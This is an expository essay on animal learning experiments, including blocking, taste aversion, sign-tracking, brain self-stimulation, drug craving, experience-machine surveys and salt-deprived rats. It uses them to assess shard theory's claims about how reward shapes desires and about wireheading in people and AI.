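Vᵢ, the value of cue i, is how strongly the cue makes the animal expect the outcome. ΣV is the total value of all the cues present, and λ is the highest value the outcome can support, which is 0 when there is no outcome. The salience αᵢ measures how noticeable the cue is, and β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. The part in brackets is the prediction error, which is the same for every cue present.

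Suppose αβ is 0.3 for each cue and λ is 1. A cue trained alone goes from 0 to 0.3 on the first trial. The error is then 0.7, so the second trial adds 0.21, bringing the value to 0.51. After n trials the value is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or 0.97 after ten. If a second, equally noticeable cue is then added, the remaining error is about 0.028. The two cues gain equally until the error is gone, so the second cue ends up with about 0.014. If both cues had been present from the start, each would have ended up with 0.5.

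| Trials with the first cue alone | First cue's value by then | Second cue's final value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.014 |

In this rule, a head start matters more than salience. If one cue is twice as noticeable as the other and they begin together, it ends up with two thirds of the total value. If it is added after ten trials with the other cue alone, it ends up with only about 0.019 of the total. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (2026), which discusses how experience changes the salience of cues, gives the example of a squirrel that first encounters a fruit tree in a season when the tree has no smell. The squirrel learns to find fallen fruit by the tree's shape. When the smell returns, it is more noticeable than the shape, but the squirrel keeps using the shape, and later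 it ignores the smell even when it can't see the tree.

Blocking is also stronger than the order effect in the two-feature calculation for juice, because the late cue stops gaining almost at once.

Blocking supports Pope and Turner's account of wireheading. Someone who learns about reward circuits at twenty already has friends, food and music that predict most of her rewards, so little prediction error is left to give the new concept value. But a cue gets this head start only from rewarded trials. If an animal has known a cue for years without reward, the cue still has a value of 0, and the rule gives it no advantage over a new one. The conjecture therefore requires prediction to supply one concept before another, and enough rewards to arrive before the second concept forms. The gap is many years for reward circuits, but it may be very short for juice and sweetness.

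The rule fails on the experiments that begin without reward. When A and B are paired before either has any value, no reward is expected and none arrives, so the error is 0 and no value changes. The rats should therefore learn nothing from the pairings, and presenting a tone alone should not impair later learning. The rule also predicts the opposite of the result in the second experiment by Sharpe and colleagues. By then B has a value near 1, so when A and B are paired without food, the error is about −1 and A should come to predict the absence of food. Value-based methods that update at every step can avoid this last mistake, because A can gain value when B raises the expected reward.

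### How dependable blocking is

Blocking is less reliable than its prominence in textbooks suggests. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reports 15 attempts to produce it in mice and rats, some using shocks and others food. None gave a significant result. The combined data gave a Bayes factor of 0.13, meaning they were nearly eight times as likely without a blocking effect as with one.

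For their last experiment, Maes and colleagues registered the plan in advance and copied a published study that had found blocking. Thirty rats had 150 pairings of one sound with food, and another thirty had the same number with a different sound. All sixty then had 50 trials in which the first sound and a light came together before food. Neither group responded to the light afterwards, though a day of training with the light alone showed that they could learn about it. The credit had gone to the sound instead of the light, whether or not the rats already knew that the sound meant food. Because both groups responded so little, this experiment had little chance of revealing blocking. But when Maes and colleagues left out the three experiments that might have had this problem, the Bayes factor was still 0.16.

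Maes and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier successes came from poor control groups. Kamin's control rats received no shocks in the first phase, so the other group was more used to shocks by the time of the test, which alone could have made that group less fearful. They avoided this problem by giving their control animals the same number of shocks or pellets with another cue.

Others have defended blocking. Soto (2017) argues that older models can't explain these failures but that newer ones may, because they take into account whether the competing cues come through the same sense. *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, the reply to Soto, acknowledges that 10 of the 15 experiments used cues from one sense. The other five, which used a light and a sound as competing cues and included the exact replication, didn't produce blocking either. Seraganian (2022),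 in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, raises further objections, such as the salience of the cues and the use of only one kind of control group.

Other species do show the effect. *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning* trained crickets to connect a visual pattern with a reward, then added an odour. These crickets gained no significant preference for the odour, while crickets that had first received the pattern and the reward separately gained a clear one. The effect can be small in people. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* tested 200 people on which foods cause an allergy and found a difference of 0.15 standard deviations.

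Blocking is probably real, then, but nobody can yet specify the conditions it depends on. Long experience might weaken it. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite experiments in which overshadowing, the competition between cues introduced together, fades with more training and longer presentations of the cues. In the rule, ten trials are enough to permanently block a cue added later, but a child sees her friend, her friend's house and her friend's smile thousands of times, and the competition among them may not last.

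### Taste with illness, light with shock

Which cue gets the credit also depends on the kind of outcome. *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) reported this in rats that drank saccharin-flavoured water from a spout, where each lick also set off a light and a noise. Lithium or radiation then made some of the rats ill, and others got a shock to the feet. When the cues were tested separately, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite. Every rat had met the same cues at the same moment, so the order of the cues can't explain the difference.

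The original study is famous but had no control groups. Domjan (2015), in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, reviews the later work, much of it from his own laboratory. One worry was that illness simply makes rats warier of tastes for a while, and shock makes them warier of lights and sounds. Domjan and Van Miller found that both effects occur but wear off within hours. In 1981 they ran a version with a single training trial, in which each rat tasted saccharin or saw a flash of light and then became ill or got a shock. The next day each rat got the illness or shock it had missed, so that all had experienced both before the test. The rats almost completely avoided the taste that had come before illness and the light that had come before a shock. The other two combinations produced no sign of learning.

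Adult rats could have learned from experience that stomach trouble usually follows food. To rule this out, Domjan and his colleagues tested rat pups one day after birth. The pups couldn't yet see or hear, so the feel of a cardboard surface replaced the light. Illness made the pups avoid the taste but not the cardboard, and a shock did the opposite. An inborn bias is a much more likely explanation than experience in the womb.

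The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't produce this pattern. It has one number for each cue and one for each outcome, so taste can become a stronger predictor than light when the outcome is illness only if taste has the higher salience. Taste should then also become the stronger predictor when the outcome is a shock. Giving each pair of cue and outcome its own learning rate would fit the results without explaining them.

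Pope and Turner can accept a bias like this without giving up information inaccessibility. Taste reaches the brain along its own nerves, so genes could favour links between taste and illness without having to find any learned concept. The bias would also help explain how the juice gets the credit when the baby's gut detects it after she has started watching the dog. Adult rats can connect a taste with illness that comes four to six hours later. If something similar holds for sugar in the gut, the credit would tend to go to what she last tasted. The bias can't be a strict rule, because the sweet-blind mice learned to prefer one side of a cage.

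However, this inborn bias favours the taste, a sensation, over the pouch, the object that Pope and Turner argue the baby comes to care about.

### The lever or the food tray

Animals given the same training can also differ in which cue attracts them. Flagel, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning*, used two lines of rats, bred over 20 generations for either high or low activity in a new place. A lever came out of the wall for eight seconds, and then food arrived in a tray elsewhere, whatever the rats did. The ten rats from the active line learned to rush to the lever and handle it, while the ten from the other line learned to go to the tray and wait. Researchers call the first behaviour sign-tracking and the second goal-tracking.

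Both lines learned at the same rate, so the lever predicted food equally well for both. But when the rats could poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear without food, the sign-trackers poked more than the goal-trackers. The goal-trackers still poked more than rats for which lever and food had been unrelated, so the lever was rewarding to them too. The Rescorla-Wagner rule gives the lever a single value, which should be the same in both lines, and doesn't explain why one line goes to the lever and the other to the tray.

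Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine in five rats from each line. In the sign-trackers, the response to the lever grew with training and the response to the food shrank, as a prediction error should. In the goal-trackers, the response to the food didn't shrink. During the first seven sessions, the experimenters also gave some rats a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, then tested them without it. The sign-tracking line still didn't approach the lever, but the goal-tracking line went to the tray as though the drug hadn't affected learning.

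Later findings are mostly consistent with this. According to Neuroscience News' *How Dopamine Shapes Risky Reward Behaviors*, Ethan Herring, Sara Morrison and colleagues (2025) used light to switch off rats' dopamine neurons at the moment of reward, which suppressed learning of sign-tracking but not goal-tracking. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes* found a smaller difference between the two. D1 dopamine receptors were necessary for learning both behaviours, while D2 receptors were necessary only for learning sign-tracking.

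These results support shard theory's distinction between knowing that something leads to a reward and being drawn to it. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that sign-tracking persists when the food loses its appeal, which seems to make it more shard-like than goal-tracking. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that a later study disputes this finding.

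The results from the two bred lines of rats are harder to reconcile with Pope's guess that genes shape behaviour mostly through the reward circuits. Both lines got the same food, and breeding seems to have changed which cue got the credit. The sign-tracking line did release more dopamine in response to rewards before training, so its reward circuits may also have differed. But ordinary rats with similar dopamine levels at the start also split into sign-trackers and goal-trackers, which suggests that the strength of the reward isn't the whole explanation.

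### What this means for the ordering conjecture

The animal experiments support part of the conjecture. Cues compete for credit, and a cue that already predicts a reward can sometimes keep a later one from gaining much credit. The experiments give much less support to the idea that whichever concept forms first through prediction will get the credit. To test that idea, an experimenter could expose animals to one cue early and another late, both without reward, and then present the two together before food. Latent inhibition suggests that the later cue would gain more credit.

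Inborn biases could also explain some of why people's desires are more alike than their experiences, which Pope and Turner attribute to the order of learning. A child who has concepts of a friend, a face, approval and a pleasant feeling may come to want some of them more easily because of the kind of reward involved, whichever she learned first. But the clear evidence concerns broad kinds of input, such as taste and touch, and a bias towards friends in particular would need separate evidence.

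The experiments have mixed implications for Turner's compliment. If John's praise already predicts the good feeling, blocking implies that thoughts of careful work will gain little value when added to it. The result with cue A is more encouraging, since rats learned to work for A just because it had come before something they already valued. Turner might therefore do better to think about the spring's work first and the compliment right afterwards. In his own account the compliment comes first, and none of these experiments tested that order.

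## Pleasure itself: brain stimulation, drugs and the desire for reward

When Turner thinks "this feels good because John complimented me", the thought contains a concept of feeling good as well as a concept of John. The concept of feeling good could also come up before a meal or a joke. If it gains credit each time, a person could come to want the feeling more than John, the meal or the joke.

Pope and Turner think people mostly come to want the things that lead to reward, rather than reward itself. In *Shard Theory*, they use this to explain why most adults don't want to wirehead. Suppose the baby who wants juice grows up and hears of a device that would trigger her reward circuits directly. Her world model predicts that she would spend her days using it and drink little juice. The device would produce plenty of the reward signal that built her desires for juice, friends and music, but none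 of these is a desire for the signal itself. Her juice shard bids for plans that lead to juice, so it bids against using the device, and her shards for friends and music do the same.

Turner makes the general argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). His example is a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The reward from the first bite strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had also been thinking "eating pizza sure will activate my reward circuitry", the reward would have strengthened that thought too, and after enough repetitions the person would care about reward for its own sake. But a reward doesn't create such thoughts, and Turner sees no more reason to expect them early in learning than thoughts about the colour of the walls.

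Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without pizza over pizza without reward. Theorems guarantee that, under certain conditions, some algorithms will learn to collect as much reward as possible. Turner points out that if those conditions held for people, anyone who would find cocaine extremely rewarding would end up crossing the world to take it. They don't hold, because people don't try everything, and someone who can foresee addiction has a reason not to try cocaine.

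In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't use a model of the world. This leaves out much of human choice, because people do plan with such a model. Turner expects similar conclusions for learners that plan, but he thinks the answer probably depends on how much they search through possible futures when they choose.

Pope and Turner accept that desires for pleasure can form too, though Turner expects them to be weaker than other desires. But in a footnote he guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. That is very close to the choice that defines a reward optimiser. His argument holds only if pleasure and the reward signal are different things, as he believes they are. Even then, it explains why people don't want a signal in the midbrain,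 but not why they would want the pizza more than the feeling.

### A feeling that comes with every reward

Only active concepts gain credit, so the concept of a reward circuit can't gain any in a baby who has never heard of one. But she could have a concept of feeling good early on, and it could gain credit from more kinds of reward than the concept of any object. Juice comes before one kind of reward and a friend before another, but the expectation of feeling good can come before all of them.

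The Rescorla-Wagner rule shows how large this advantage could be. Suppose a child gets rewards from ten things, one at a time, and the expectation of feeling good is active each time and just as noticeable as the thing. If all the values start at 0, each gain for one of the things comes with an equal gain for the feeling. The feeling's value, P, is therefore the sum of the ten other values. Learning stops when the feeling and any one thing together predict the full reward, which is 1. If each thing ends with the value V, then

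P = 10V and P + V = 1

so P is about 0.91 and V is about 0.09.

One reply is that the objects come before the concept of feeling good, so they have already received the credit for reward. In a later essay on TurnTrout, Turner writes that people value their friends, happiness and interests long before they learn about the brain's reward system. He no longer uses this argument for language models, which already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins, but he thinks it still seems to apply to people. The calculation supports the reply at first. If each of the ten things has ten rewarded trials before the concept of feeling good exists, the feeling ends up with only 0.03.

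It works less well once the child meets new things, because they have no head start. The table is based on the assumption that she also keeps getting rewards from the old ones.

| Things valued before the concept of feeling good | Things met afterwards | Final value of feeling good | Final value of each thing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
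| 10 | 30 | 0.74 | 0.26 |

Most of what an adult enjoys probably wasn't part of their early childhood. Turner's own list also includes happiness, which is a feeling. So even if the order of learning keeps people from wanting the reward signal, they can still want to feel good.

The calculation probably overestimates the desire to feel good, since a child reaching for a beetle may be thinking only about the beetle. Even a strong desire to feel good needn't lead to wireheading, because she would have to give up everything else she wants. Even in the first row, she wants the ten things together as much as the feeling. She would be torn if she thought about all ten, but easily tempted if she thought about only one or two.

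In ordinary life it's hard to tell whether someone wants pizza or the good feeling it gives them, because either desire can lead them to go out for pizza. Brain stimulation and drugs help distinguish the two because they can provide the reward without the pizza.

### Rats that stimulate their own brains

James Olds discovered the effect of brain stimulation by accident. He was giving a rat short bursts of current through an electrode in its brain as it moved around an open area. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), the rat kept going back to where it had received the last burst.

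Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes, there were 15 rats. On each day of testing, the lever delivered current for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes. A rat counted as responding in any 30-second period in which it pressed the lever at least once. Four rats had electrodes in the septal area, just above the hypothalamus. They responded 75 to 92 per cent of the time with the current on and 6 to 21 per cent with it off. Two rats with electrodes in part of the midbrain never responded with the current on but responded 21 to 31 per cent of the time with it off, so they were probably avoiding the current.

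In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reports that some rats pressed a lever up to 7,000 times an hour for electrical stimulation of the brain. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Rats also crossed a grid that gave them painful shocks, and they put up with far more pain for brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would for food. In a maze, their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. They'd had no stimulation since the day before, so they must have remembered where to get it.

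These rats were wireheading without any concept of a reward circuit. A rat in Olds's box would step on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour anyway, because the pedal was in front of the only opening, and the current then reinforced the pressing. Lacking the concept therefore protects an animal only until it comes across the button. Turner seems to accept this, since he recommends keeping an AI away from its reward button until it can foresee what pressing it would do. He says parents should keep cocaine away from babies for much the same reason.

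It is less clear what the rats wanted. The first rat went back to a place, as the sweet-blind mice did, which fits the idea that reward attaches to whatever the animal already represents. But the septal rats pressed far less during half an hour without current, so the lever by itself did little to motivate them. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* reports a more precise version of the experiment in mice, where pressing one of two levers made a laser activate dopamine neurons. All the mice whose neurons responded to the laser came to prefer that lever. When the experimenters swapped which lever triggered the laser for three of these mice, their preference switched too. The mice may have wanted the stimulation itself, but a learner that only corrects its predictions of reward would also switch.

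Not every electrode produced endless pressing. One of Olds's rats, with an electrode in the septal area, pressed the lever about 1,000 times when it had an hour a day, and still only about 1,000 times when it had 24 hours.

### A patient who couldn't leave the dial alone

Self-stimulation can become compulsive even in a person who has much more to want than a rat in a bare box does. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who had an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. She soon noticed that it also produced erotic sensations. At the worst point, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger that turned the dial, and she often tampered with the device to increase the current. At times she begged someone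 to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length.

Shard theory explains her request fairly well. Like the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle, she was trying to manage her own context when other desires were strong enough to win. The rest of the case is harder for the theory to explain. Decades of rewards had strengthened her attachment to her family before the stimulation began, yet the desire for stimulation usually outweighed it. Blocking wouldn't have protected her either, because the current presumably brought much more reward than she had learned to expect.

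We can't tell from one patient how often this happens, and heavy use doesn't prove pleasure. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a study of two patients, concludes that people will stimulate some regions of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

### What a drug user craves

According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, rats will also stimulate their own nucleus accumbens, a region that releases dopamine and is involved in the response to drugs such as cocaine. A drug's reward should strengthen whatever thoughts led the person to take the drug, including thoughts of the pipe, the dealer's street and the high itself.

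People who have given up a drug can suddenly crave it when they see the equipment for taking it or return to a place where they took it. This resembles the attraction of sign-tracking rats to the lever. In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that repeated use makes the brain's dopamine system more sensitive to a drug and its cues. The user may then want the drug more and more without enjoying it more.

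R. J. Lamb and colleagues (1991) found that drug-seeking can continue even without noticeable pleasure. Volunteers with a history of heroin use could press a lever for injections of morphine. They kept pressing for a dose so low that they rated its effects the same as a placebo's, but they didn't keep pressing for the placebo. If they had been working only for the feeling, they should have stopped pressing for the low dose too.

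But people often start taking drugs for the feeling, and many will take a different drug if it feels similar. A desire for the high explains this substitution better than a desire for one particular drug. The two desires can probably coexist, and the desire for the drug may outlast the desire for the high.

### Entering and leaving an experience machine

In his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He argued that most of us wouldn't plug in because we want to do things and not merely have the experience of doing them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, 84 per cent of the people the philosopher Dan Weijers asked in 2014 were against plugging in. In *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018), 71 per cent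 of those who read a shorter version were also against it.

These answers would favour Pope and Turner if people refused because they cared about real friends and achievements, but they might refuse just because they dislike change. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the story. He told three groups of 24 students to imagine that their lives so far had been a simulation and asked whether they wanted to leave it. One group was told nothing about their real lives, another that they were in a maximum-security prison, and the third that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Nearly nine in ten of the prison group chose to stay in the simulation, as did about half of each of the other groups. De Brigard attributes the reluctance to plug in to status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are, and concludes that it isn't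 evidence that people value contact with reality.

Shard theory offers another explanation. The friends these students cared about were in the simulation, so leaving might have meant losing them. Weijers (2018), in workshop slides titled *Experience Machine Experiments*, reported a test of how much relationships matter. He asked 140 people online whether, ignoring the effects on others, it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine that offered vastly more enjoyable experiences but no contact with real people. Of these, 42 per cent would accept. He told another 101 people that all their friends and family had already entered machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, and 68 per cent of this group would accept.

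Pope and Turner would expect the increase, since reality no longer contained the people these participants cared about. But someone who cared only about pleasure would also find a life without friends less attractive. The first result is stronger evidence that people want things other than pleasure, because 58 per cent refused the machine even though it already offered far more pleasure than reality. Anyone who wanted only pleasure and believed the story should have accepted.

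Some of that refusal may come from how people read the question. In his 2014 study, Weijers removed irrelevant details, asked people to choose for a stranger, and balanced the story so that neither option was the status quo. Together these changes reduced opposition to the machine by 40 percentage points. Answers to an imaginary offer are also weak evidence about what people would do with a real one.

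### Whether pleasure depends on wanting something else

The philosopher and bishop Joseph Butler argued in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) that people can't want only pleasure. A meal pleases us because we were hungry for food, and revenge pleases us because we wanted to harm an enemy. If we had no desires for particular things, there would be nothing to take pleasure in. Butler accepted that people also have a general desire for their own happiness, but he thought it depended on these other desires.

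Butler's claim is close to the order Pope and Turner propose, though his is about what pleasure requires and theirs is about what the brain learns first. Butler's claim is too strong if it covers all pleasure. Babies seem to enjoy sweetness before they want any particular food, and the woman with the electrode enjoyed a current that she hadn't known to want. Nozick claims more carefully that we want certain experiences only because we first want to do the actions. He asks why we want to do them but leaves the question open. Pope and Turner's answer is that past rewards strengthened thoughts about doing things.

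The philosopher Timothy Schroeder gives reward a different role in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). In his view, to want something is to represent it as a reward, meaning that the brain's representation of it helps produce the signal that drives reward learning. A person who wants juice needn't have any concept of reward, as long as seeing or thinking of juice contributes to the signal in the right way. Desires usually come with pleasure and a tendency to act, but neither is what makes something a desire. On this view, the electrode could therefore give the woman pleasure before she wanted stimulation.

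This lets Schroeder agree with Pope and Turner that people want many things besides pleasure, even though reward is central to all their wants. The two views differ over the person who no longer enjoys cake after a mouth operation but still reaches for it. Pope and Turner count the pull towards cake as a value because it affects what the person does. Schroeder would say that if representing cake has stopped contributing to the reward signal, the person no longer wants it and only has a habit of reaching for it.

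## Salt: a craving that appears without new reward

In most of the cases so far, reward came before desire. The baby drank juice before she wanted it, and Olds's rats felt the current before they worked for it. But rats that are short of salt can be strongly drawn to an object that has only ever been followed by something disgusting.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats that had never been seriously short of salt. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater, and the rats gaped in disgust. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by a sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. The solutions arrived whatever the rats did. The rats soon learned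 to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed against the far wall when it appeared.

After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day they presented the levers without any solution, so the rats could not find out beforehand that strong salt now tasted good. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went straight to it and soon grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. The researchers scored the rats' behavior each time the lever appeared by counting approaches, sniffs and nibbles and subtracting avoidances, and the change was clear even with so few rats (p = 0.001).

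The rats almost never approached the third lever on any day, so the injections hadn't just made them more active or more attracted to levers in general. Their interest in the sugar lever didn't increase either, though it may already have been too high to rise much further. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have contributed by making the rats more inclined to approach levers. An earlier test had sorted three quarters of the rats into sign-trackers and goal-trackers, and both types changed equally.

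The salt solution didn't follow the lever again until later that day. When it did, the rats showed about 40 times as many signs of enjoyment, such as sticking out their tongues, as on any earlier day. But tasting the salt didn't make the lever more attractive. Five days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the rats lost much of their interest in the lever, even though they had enjoyed the strong solution the last time they tasted it.

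Other experiments make it less likely that the result was a fluke. Stouffer and White (2005), in *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, let rats drink salt solution in one compartment and water in another. With neither liquid present, sodium-deprived rats preferred the salt compartment and normal rats preferred the water compartment. When the experimenters swapped which rats were deprived, the preferences swapped too.

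### Why past reinforcement doesn't explain it

The Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't predict this craving. Suppose strong salt is worth −1 to a normal rat and +1 to a salt-deficient one, and αβ is 0.3 as before. After 50 pairings, the lever's value is very close to −1. The injections don't change it, because the rule changes values only after a trial. If the rat then tasted the salt and liked it, the value would rise to −0.4 after one tasting and 0.02 after two. But the rats in the first test hadn't tasted salt since the injections. Presenting the lever without salt would slowly raise its value towards 0, but never above it.

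Including the rat's bodily state in the context doesn't by itself explain the craving. A feature for "short of salt" would have been 0 in every earlier trial, so no reward or punishment could have changed its weight. The rats that Hart and colleagues made ill also changed their behaviour before they tasted the pellets again, but they had been ill after eating them. The salt-deficient rats had no good experience of strong salt.

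The direct rule from the juice calculation has trouble explaining even why the rats retreated during training. The salt came whatever they did, so retreating brought no better result than staying.

Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain works out a cue's attraction afresh each time from what the animal has learned and the state it is in. The idea is older than their experiment. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces it to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that hunger makes cues for food more attractive, just as it makes food more enjoyable. They use an equation from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which in simplified form is

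attraction now = r + log κ + γV

Here r is the cue's learned value, κ represents the current bodily state, and γV is the discounted value of whatever comes later. In the state in which the animal learned, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. If r is −1, κ rises to 10 and nothing of value comes later, the cue's attraction becomes about 1.3 (using natural logarithms). Adding log κ can make a negative value positive, which multiplying by a positive κ cannot do.

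However, the equation doesn't explain how the brain applies κ to the right lever. If the same κ applied to every cue, the third lever should have become attractive too. The brain must connect only one of the levers with salt, and Robinson and Berridge say it does this through a memory of the salty sensation itself, separate from any memory of how good or bad it was.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes proposes a mechanism for this in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024), which applies the general model from his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* to the rats. This explanation replaces his earlier attempt, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, which he now describes as having "lots of mistakes and confusions".

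Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, where a world model develops during life and produces thoughts. A thought, as he uses the word, is everything the animal has in mind at a given moment, including its perceptions, plans and expectations. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits are inborn and don't contain a world model, but they receive signals from the body and some of the senses.

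Thought assessors connect the two. They are also part of the learning subsystem, and Byrnes places them in the striatum, the amygdala and some neighbouring structures. Each takes the current thought as input and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem. One large assessor predicts valence, by which Byrnes means roughly how good or bad the current thought is as a guide to action. Hundreds of smaller ones predict bodily reactions, such as salivating, feeling sick or shivering.

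In the salt experiment, the mechanism would work as follows:

1. The rat's cortex learns to represent the lever and its sound.
2. Salt reaches the tongue. Inborn circuits in the brainstem detect it and produce the usual reactions to salt.
3. The same circuits send a signal that corrects the salt assessor. If the assessor predicted no salt while the rat was thinking of the lever, it learns to predict salt the next time.
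4. After many pairings, the sight of the lever is enough to make the assessor predict salt. A rat with plenty of sodium has an inborn circuit that responds to this prediction with negative valence, so the rat turns away.
5. The injections change the state of the steering subsystem. The assessor still makes the same prediction, but the inborn circuit now responds with positive valence. The thought of going to the lever therefore gets support, and the rat goes.

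In a simple model, a lever's valence is s × g, where s is the strength of the salt prediction and g is an inborn weight that depends on the body's need for sodium. After training, s is about 1 for the salt lever and 0 for the other two. If the injections change g from −1 to +1, the valence of the salt lever goes from −1 to +1, while the other levers' valences don't change. Because the rat only has to learn which lever predicts salt, and not how much salt is worth, it can respond correctly the first time it encounters the salt lever while needing sodium.

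This leaves out the valence assessor, which has learned from at least 50 bad experiences with the lever and should still predict something bad. For the mechanism to work, the inborn response to expected salt has to outweigh that prediction. In Byrnes's model, the steering subsystem can override the valence assessor, but the experiment doesn't show how strong the override is or when it applies.

Robinson and Berridge also examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that neurons produce after being active. Salt-deficient rats that saw the salt lever had much more Fos than normal rats in several regions, including the nucleus accumbens, where Byrnes places some of the assessors. Salt-deficient rats that didn't see the lever had smaller increases in fewer regions. These results fit a mechanism that combines a cue with a need, but they can't show which active cells made the rats approach.

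### Why thirsty rats didn't do the same

Animals don't always adjust this quickly to a new need. Byrnes compares the salt experiment with one by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Other rats that had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training pressed the lever much more. Rats apparently have to learn from experience that sugar water is good for thirst.

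Byrnes suggests that timing mostly explains the difference. In the salt experiment, the solution arrived as the lever went back into the wall. To get sugar water, the rat had to press a lever, walk to another part of the cage and open a flap. Byrnes proposes that predictions of bodily reactions fade when the outcome is even a few seconds and steps away, while predictions of valence extend much further. If so, the thought of pressing the lever would produce almost no expectation of drinking for the steering subsystem to respond to.

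A 1992 finding by Balleine supports this. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when they were full, but they didn't then open the flap to get the food, so fullness affected the last step before eating and not the one before it. The smell of food behind the flap could explain part of this, but a later experiment also found that experience mattered less for immediate results than for distant ones. Timing might also explain why the rats in Sharpe and colleagues' experiment wouldn't work for cue A, which came before another sound and not directly before food.

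The proposal can fit many results, which makes it harder to test. Byrnes admits that salt and sugar water might differ for some other reason, and that someone could accept his whole framework and still not know what happened in a particular experiment.

### What shard theory would have to add

Shard theory already allows for inborn circuits that depend on the body's needs, since Pope and Turner's sugar circuit fires only when the baby is hungry. A salt circuit could work the same way. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons in normal rats became less active than usual when the rats tasted salt. In sodium-depleted rats, salt made these neurons more active than sugar had. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models such responses with a standard reinforcement learner plus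 a term for how far the body is from its normal balance.

A circuit that responds only to the taste of salt would explain why deficient rats enjoy salt and would work for it afterwards, but not why they went to the lever before tasting salt in that state. One reply in the online discussion *I wonder how the following behavioral patterns fit into Shard Theory* acknowledges that a version of the theory with only reinforcement and self-supervised learning "loses points" on the rats, and says the result suggests some other mechanism.

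Defenders of that version could question whether the need was new. Byrnes points out that the rats may have been slightly short of salt at times, and that their ordinary food probably tasted slightly salty. Past rewards could then have built a small salt shard that was active only when sodium was low. The injections would have activated it strongly, the world model would have predicted salt after the lever, and the shard would have steered the rats towards it. Byrnes doesn't favour this explanation but thinks it worth checking. Experimenters could give young rats their sodium through a stomach tube, so that the rats rarely tasted salt, and see whether they still approached the lever.

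A 1983 experiment, which Byrnes describes in simplified form, raises another problem for the idea of a salt shard that bids for plans. Rats spent time in a cage with salt water behind one door and plain water behind the other. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door and the other door opened by itself. For the rest, it was the other way round. When the experimenters made the rats salt-deficient and disconnected the lever, both groups pressed it equally often. Rats that had tasted more salt water in the cage pressed more, so they hadn't forgotten it. But if a salt shard had been choosing plans by their predicted results, the rats whose lever had brought salt water should have pressed more than the others.

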